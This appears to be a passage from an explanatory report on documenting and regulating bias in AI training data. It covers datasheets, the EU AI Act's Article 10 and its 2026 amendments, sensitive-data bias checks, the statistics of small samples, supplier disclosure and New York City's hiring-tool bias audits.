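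The best-known standard form is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). The makers of a dataset answer questions under seven headings:

- why they created it
- what it contains, and what is missing
- how they collected it and chose the examples
- how they cleaned and labelled it
- which uses it suits, and which it does not
- how they will distribute it
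- who will maintain it

Honest answers under the third and fourth headings would have shown that investigators opened far more construction files than restaurant files, and that someone labelled the unopened files "no fraud". This was the registry's main problem, and a reader could have spotted the bias without statistics.

Teams do not fill in such forms reliably. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet. The researchers found that existing documentation was mostly improvised. The practitioners struggled to judge what an outsider would need to know, and they did not connect the questions with the harm a model might do. They wanted forms that fit their own projects and tools, with answers filled in automatically where possible. Automation could supply the number of records or the date of collection, but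 it could not explain why investigators distrusted builders.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) is a larger study that used public documents instead of interviews. It examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may pay more attention to datasets that are already popular. The section on risks and limitations, which matters most for bias, had the smallest share of the text.

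Gopinath and colleagues suggest recording more than the original datasheet does, including whether each item is a real observation, an artificial example or a model-assigned label, and whether a person has checked it. This would help an organization that mixes old letters with generated ones. But neither Heger and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared the errors of models built with and without good documentation, so the benefit to accuracy or fairness is still an assumption. The form's usefulness also depends on who fills it in. At the registry, a data scientist could describe every column correctly without knowing how the investigators chose their files.

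## What laws and standards require of training data

Datasheets are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make much of what they record a legal requirement for some models, mainly through Article 10. As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with that article yet.

### Which models and organizations the duty covers

Article 10 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. This group probably includes many X-ray models like those in the experiments. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The listed uses include recruitment, eligibility for public benefits, and credit scoring, according to INNOQ's paraphrase of the annex.

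The European Commission's *Essential Services* describes systems that decide whether people are entitled to a benefit, so it probably covers a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check. A listed system can be exempt from the rules under certain conditions, but never if it profiles individuals, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

It is less clear whether Article 10 covers the registry's fraud model, which scores companies, because company registration does not obviously fit any listed use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of other systems that can be biased. The registry's model resembles those tools, so Article 10 probably would not bind it.

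National law may still apply. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Danish public authorities must be able to document that an AI system considered all the necessary information and only fair and objective factors.

The provider must meet Article 10. A provider is an organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An agency that builds its own model is therefore a provider. An organization that only uses a system is a deployer and has lighter duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. A deployer must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system.

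The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or giving another system a high-risk purpose. This matters for organizations that fine-tune a purchased model. The EU was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification in June 2026, when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* came out.

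### Article 10, requirement by requirement

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text. Its second paragraph lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must address for training, validation and test data. The right-hand column shows what the registry would write about its builders and restaurants if the article applied to it.

| Matter | The registry's entry |
|---|---|
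| Design choices | The model predicts fraud that an investigator confirmed |
| Collection and origin of the data | Investigators opened half of the construction files and a tenth of the restaurant files |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Someone recorded unopened files as "no fraud" |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | An unopened file belongs to an honest firm |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | 200 known frauds among builders, 40 among restaurants |
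| Examination for bias | A fresh investigation of randomly chosen firms |
| Measures against any bias found | Drop the unopened files |
| Gaps, and how to address them | No outcome for 9,000 restaurants; investigate a few hundred of them |

The entry on assumptions may be the most useful. The makers of the US hospital model would have had to write down their assumption that a patient's costs represent need for care, and a doctor who read this could have objected. But the article cannot ensure that anyone with the right knowledge reads the entry.

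The examination for bias covers only biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A bias against builders might fall outside it, because a trade is not a protected characteristic. The article stresses cases in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as when a model's next training set is drawn from the firms it flagged.

The third paragraph requires data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound impossible to meet. The article sets no acceptable error rate, so a provider whose labels are 5% wrong cannot tell from the text whether it has done enough.

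Data can be "representative" without matching the proportions of the population. The data must have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on which the system will be used, and a provider may combine several datasets to achieve this. Sampling partnerships at two and a half times their share of the population, as in the earlier example, therefore seems compatible with the article.

The fourth paragraph requires training data to reflect the setting where the system will operate. A provider selling the pneumonia model to the hospital in Indiana would have had to consider how that hospital differed from the two that supplied the training images.

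Chambers notes that neither the Act nor Danish law defines "bias". The guide suggests that an organization that follows the principles of data protection law, including fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary, will have no bias "on paper, at least". That qualification matters because the US hospital model was biased despite accurate records.

### The timetable in December 2026

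The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | Already applies |
| Article 10 for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
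| Article 10 for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private company's older system is exempt until its design changes significantly, and a supplier can sell new copies of the old design after the deadline. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the system unchanged, which could discourage the improvements to training data that the Act is meant to produce. The Act does not settle whether retraining on better data counts as a significant change in design, so the strength of this incentive is uncertain.

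Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. The criticism seems fair for Article 10, whose substance hardly changed.

### Standards that are not ready

A European standard could define "sufficiently representative" in practical terms for providers. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal. The Commission asked for such standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only a standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its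 work, and those on datasets and on bias were still in development.

CERRE reports that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards and guidance were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Providers may therefore have to comply before they know what the standards will require.

VDE, a German engineering association, names three existing international standards that fit Article 10: ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality, ISO/IEC 8183 on the life cycle of data, and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in an organization. ISO and IEC have also published ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression models. A registry could use these documents today to decide what to measure and record. Following them does not create the legal presumption, and a certificate for good management does not measure a model's errors.

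### Sensitive data for bias checks

An organization has to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using such information unless an exception applies. The list of protected data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, includes ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on it, so Amsterdam could count errors by nationality without relying on such an exception.

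The prohibition protects people. For example, a list of welfare applicants by religion could leak, or a later government could misuse it. But without this information, nobody can measure the bias directly.

The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias was originally in Article 10 and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, including models like the registry's. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for processing under the exception to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

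An organization that relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
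- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

In Amsterdam, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared in the retest, then reversed in live use. An organization that deleted its sensitive data after a successful retest, as the deletion rule may require, would have to collect them again to notice such a reversal. A cautious reading of the rule is that a bias is not "corrected" until the organization has checked for it in live use, but a regulator might disagree.

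The ban on sharing also complicates outside audits. Reporters or researchers can send their tests to the organization and receive only totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, but then they have to trust the organization to run the tests properly.

Article 4a only gives permission. Organizations that use it for systems outside the high-risk rules are not required to look for bias, and applicants do not have to state their ethnicity.

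### How little forty records can show

Even with permission, a small group may supply too few records. If a city tests a welfare model on 2,000 applications and 2% of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority, only about 40 of the applications come from that group.

| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 1,960 |
| With nothing wrong in the application | 30 | 1,500 |
| Of those, wrongly flagged | 3 | 75 |
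| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| 95% range for the underlying rate | 2% to 27% | 4% to 6% |

The model appears to treat the minority twice as badly. But the usual margin of error for the minority is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 30) = 11 percentage points

which would put the lower end of the range below zero. That formula is unreliable for so few cases, so the table uses an exact calculation. The underlying rate could be less than half of everyone else's or more than five times as high. Had the model flagged one person fewer, the measured rate would have been 6.7%.

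The city would need about 190 minority applicants with nothing wrong in their applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 5%, which means more than 12,000 applications in all. If half the minority applicants declined to state their ethnicity, it would need about 25,000 applications. The city could combine several years of applications, but it would have to justify keeping the sensitive data that long, and the model or the applicants might change in the meantime.

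Extra sampling would be quicker if the city can lawfully invite more people from the group to take part in a test, because it would not have to process thousands of other applications first. If it cannot, it should record the group as a gap under Article 10 and not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equal treatment.

### What a buyer can learn about a model

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give buyers instructions that include, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. The provider must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or other component, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

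If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known limitations and give access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and made breaches punishable by fines. However, the duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers may not make this change. The supplier of a language model could put that in its standard terms, and the registry would then have little bargaining power.

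The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Providers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and providers of models released earlier have until August 2027. The Commission's template requires them to list the main public datasets, the types of private and synthetic data, and the most heavily used web domains. A registry could learn from the summary that its supplier collected text from a particular news site, but not how much text in a minority dialect a filter removed, because the template does not require that figure.

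Voluntary disclosure has been poor. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

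Even if the supplier discloses little, the buyer can test the model on its own cases. It can have caseworkers label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, count the model's errors by group, and submit pairs of cases that differ in one detail. The buyer should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and the contract should require notice of such changes. The buyer must also keep outputs long enough to compare them with actual outcomes. Six months of logs may be enough to check whether a signature was missing, but a bankruptcy or fraud conviction can take years.

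Even if the tests do not explain an error, they can give the buyer grounds to refuse the model, restrict its use, or demand an explanation from the supplier.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

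The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 200 men (20%) and 24 of 200 women (12%), the ratio for women is 12 / 20 = 0.6. Auditors also calculate ratios by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these with sex.

Unlike Article 10, the law regulates the tool's output rather than its training data, so an employer can comply without knowing anything about that data. The ratio is easy to calculate because it requires no record of who would have done the job well, but without that record it can't distinguish wrong rejections from right ones. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would exclude a minority only slightly smaller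 than the one in the welfare example.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because they may not have used such a tool or may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

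### Does compliance reduce bias?

The New York studies measured whether employers published audits, not whether hiring became fairer. To measure fairness, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the law, or from similar employers outside the city. Published audits alone are a poor substitute because employers with bad results have a reason to stop using the tool or withhold the audit.

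Article 10 has no results to measure yet. Some of the steps it requires have reduced bias elsewhere, for example when the US hospital model's manufacturer replaced the cost label. But under Article 10, a city could take the same steps as Amsterdam, keep thorough records of its model, and still have a biased model.

The exemption for older systems may allow a better test after December 2027, when researchers could compare the errors of new systems with those of similar, exempt older ones. They would have to account for the age of the older models and the possibility that suppliers rushed their weakest products to market before the deadline.
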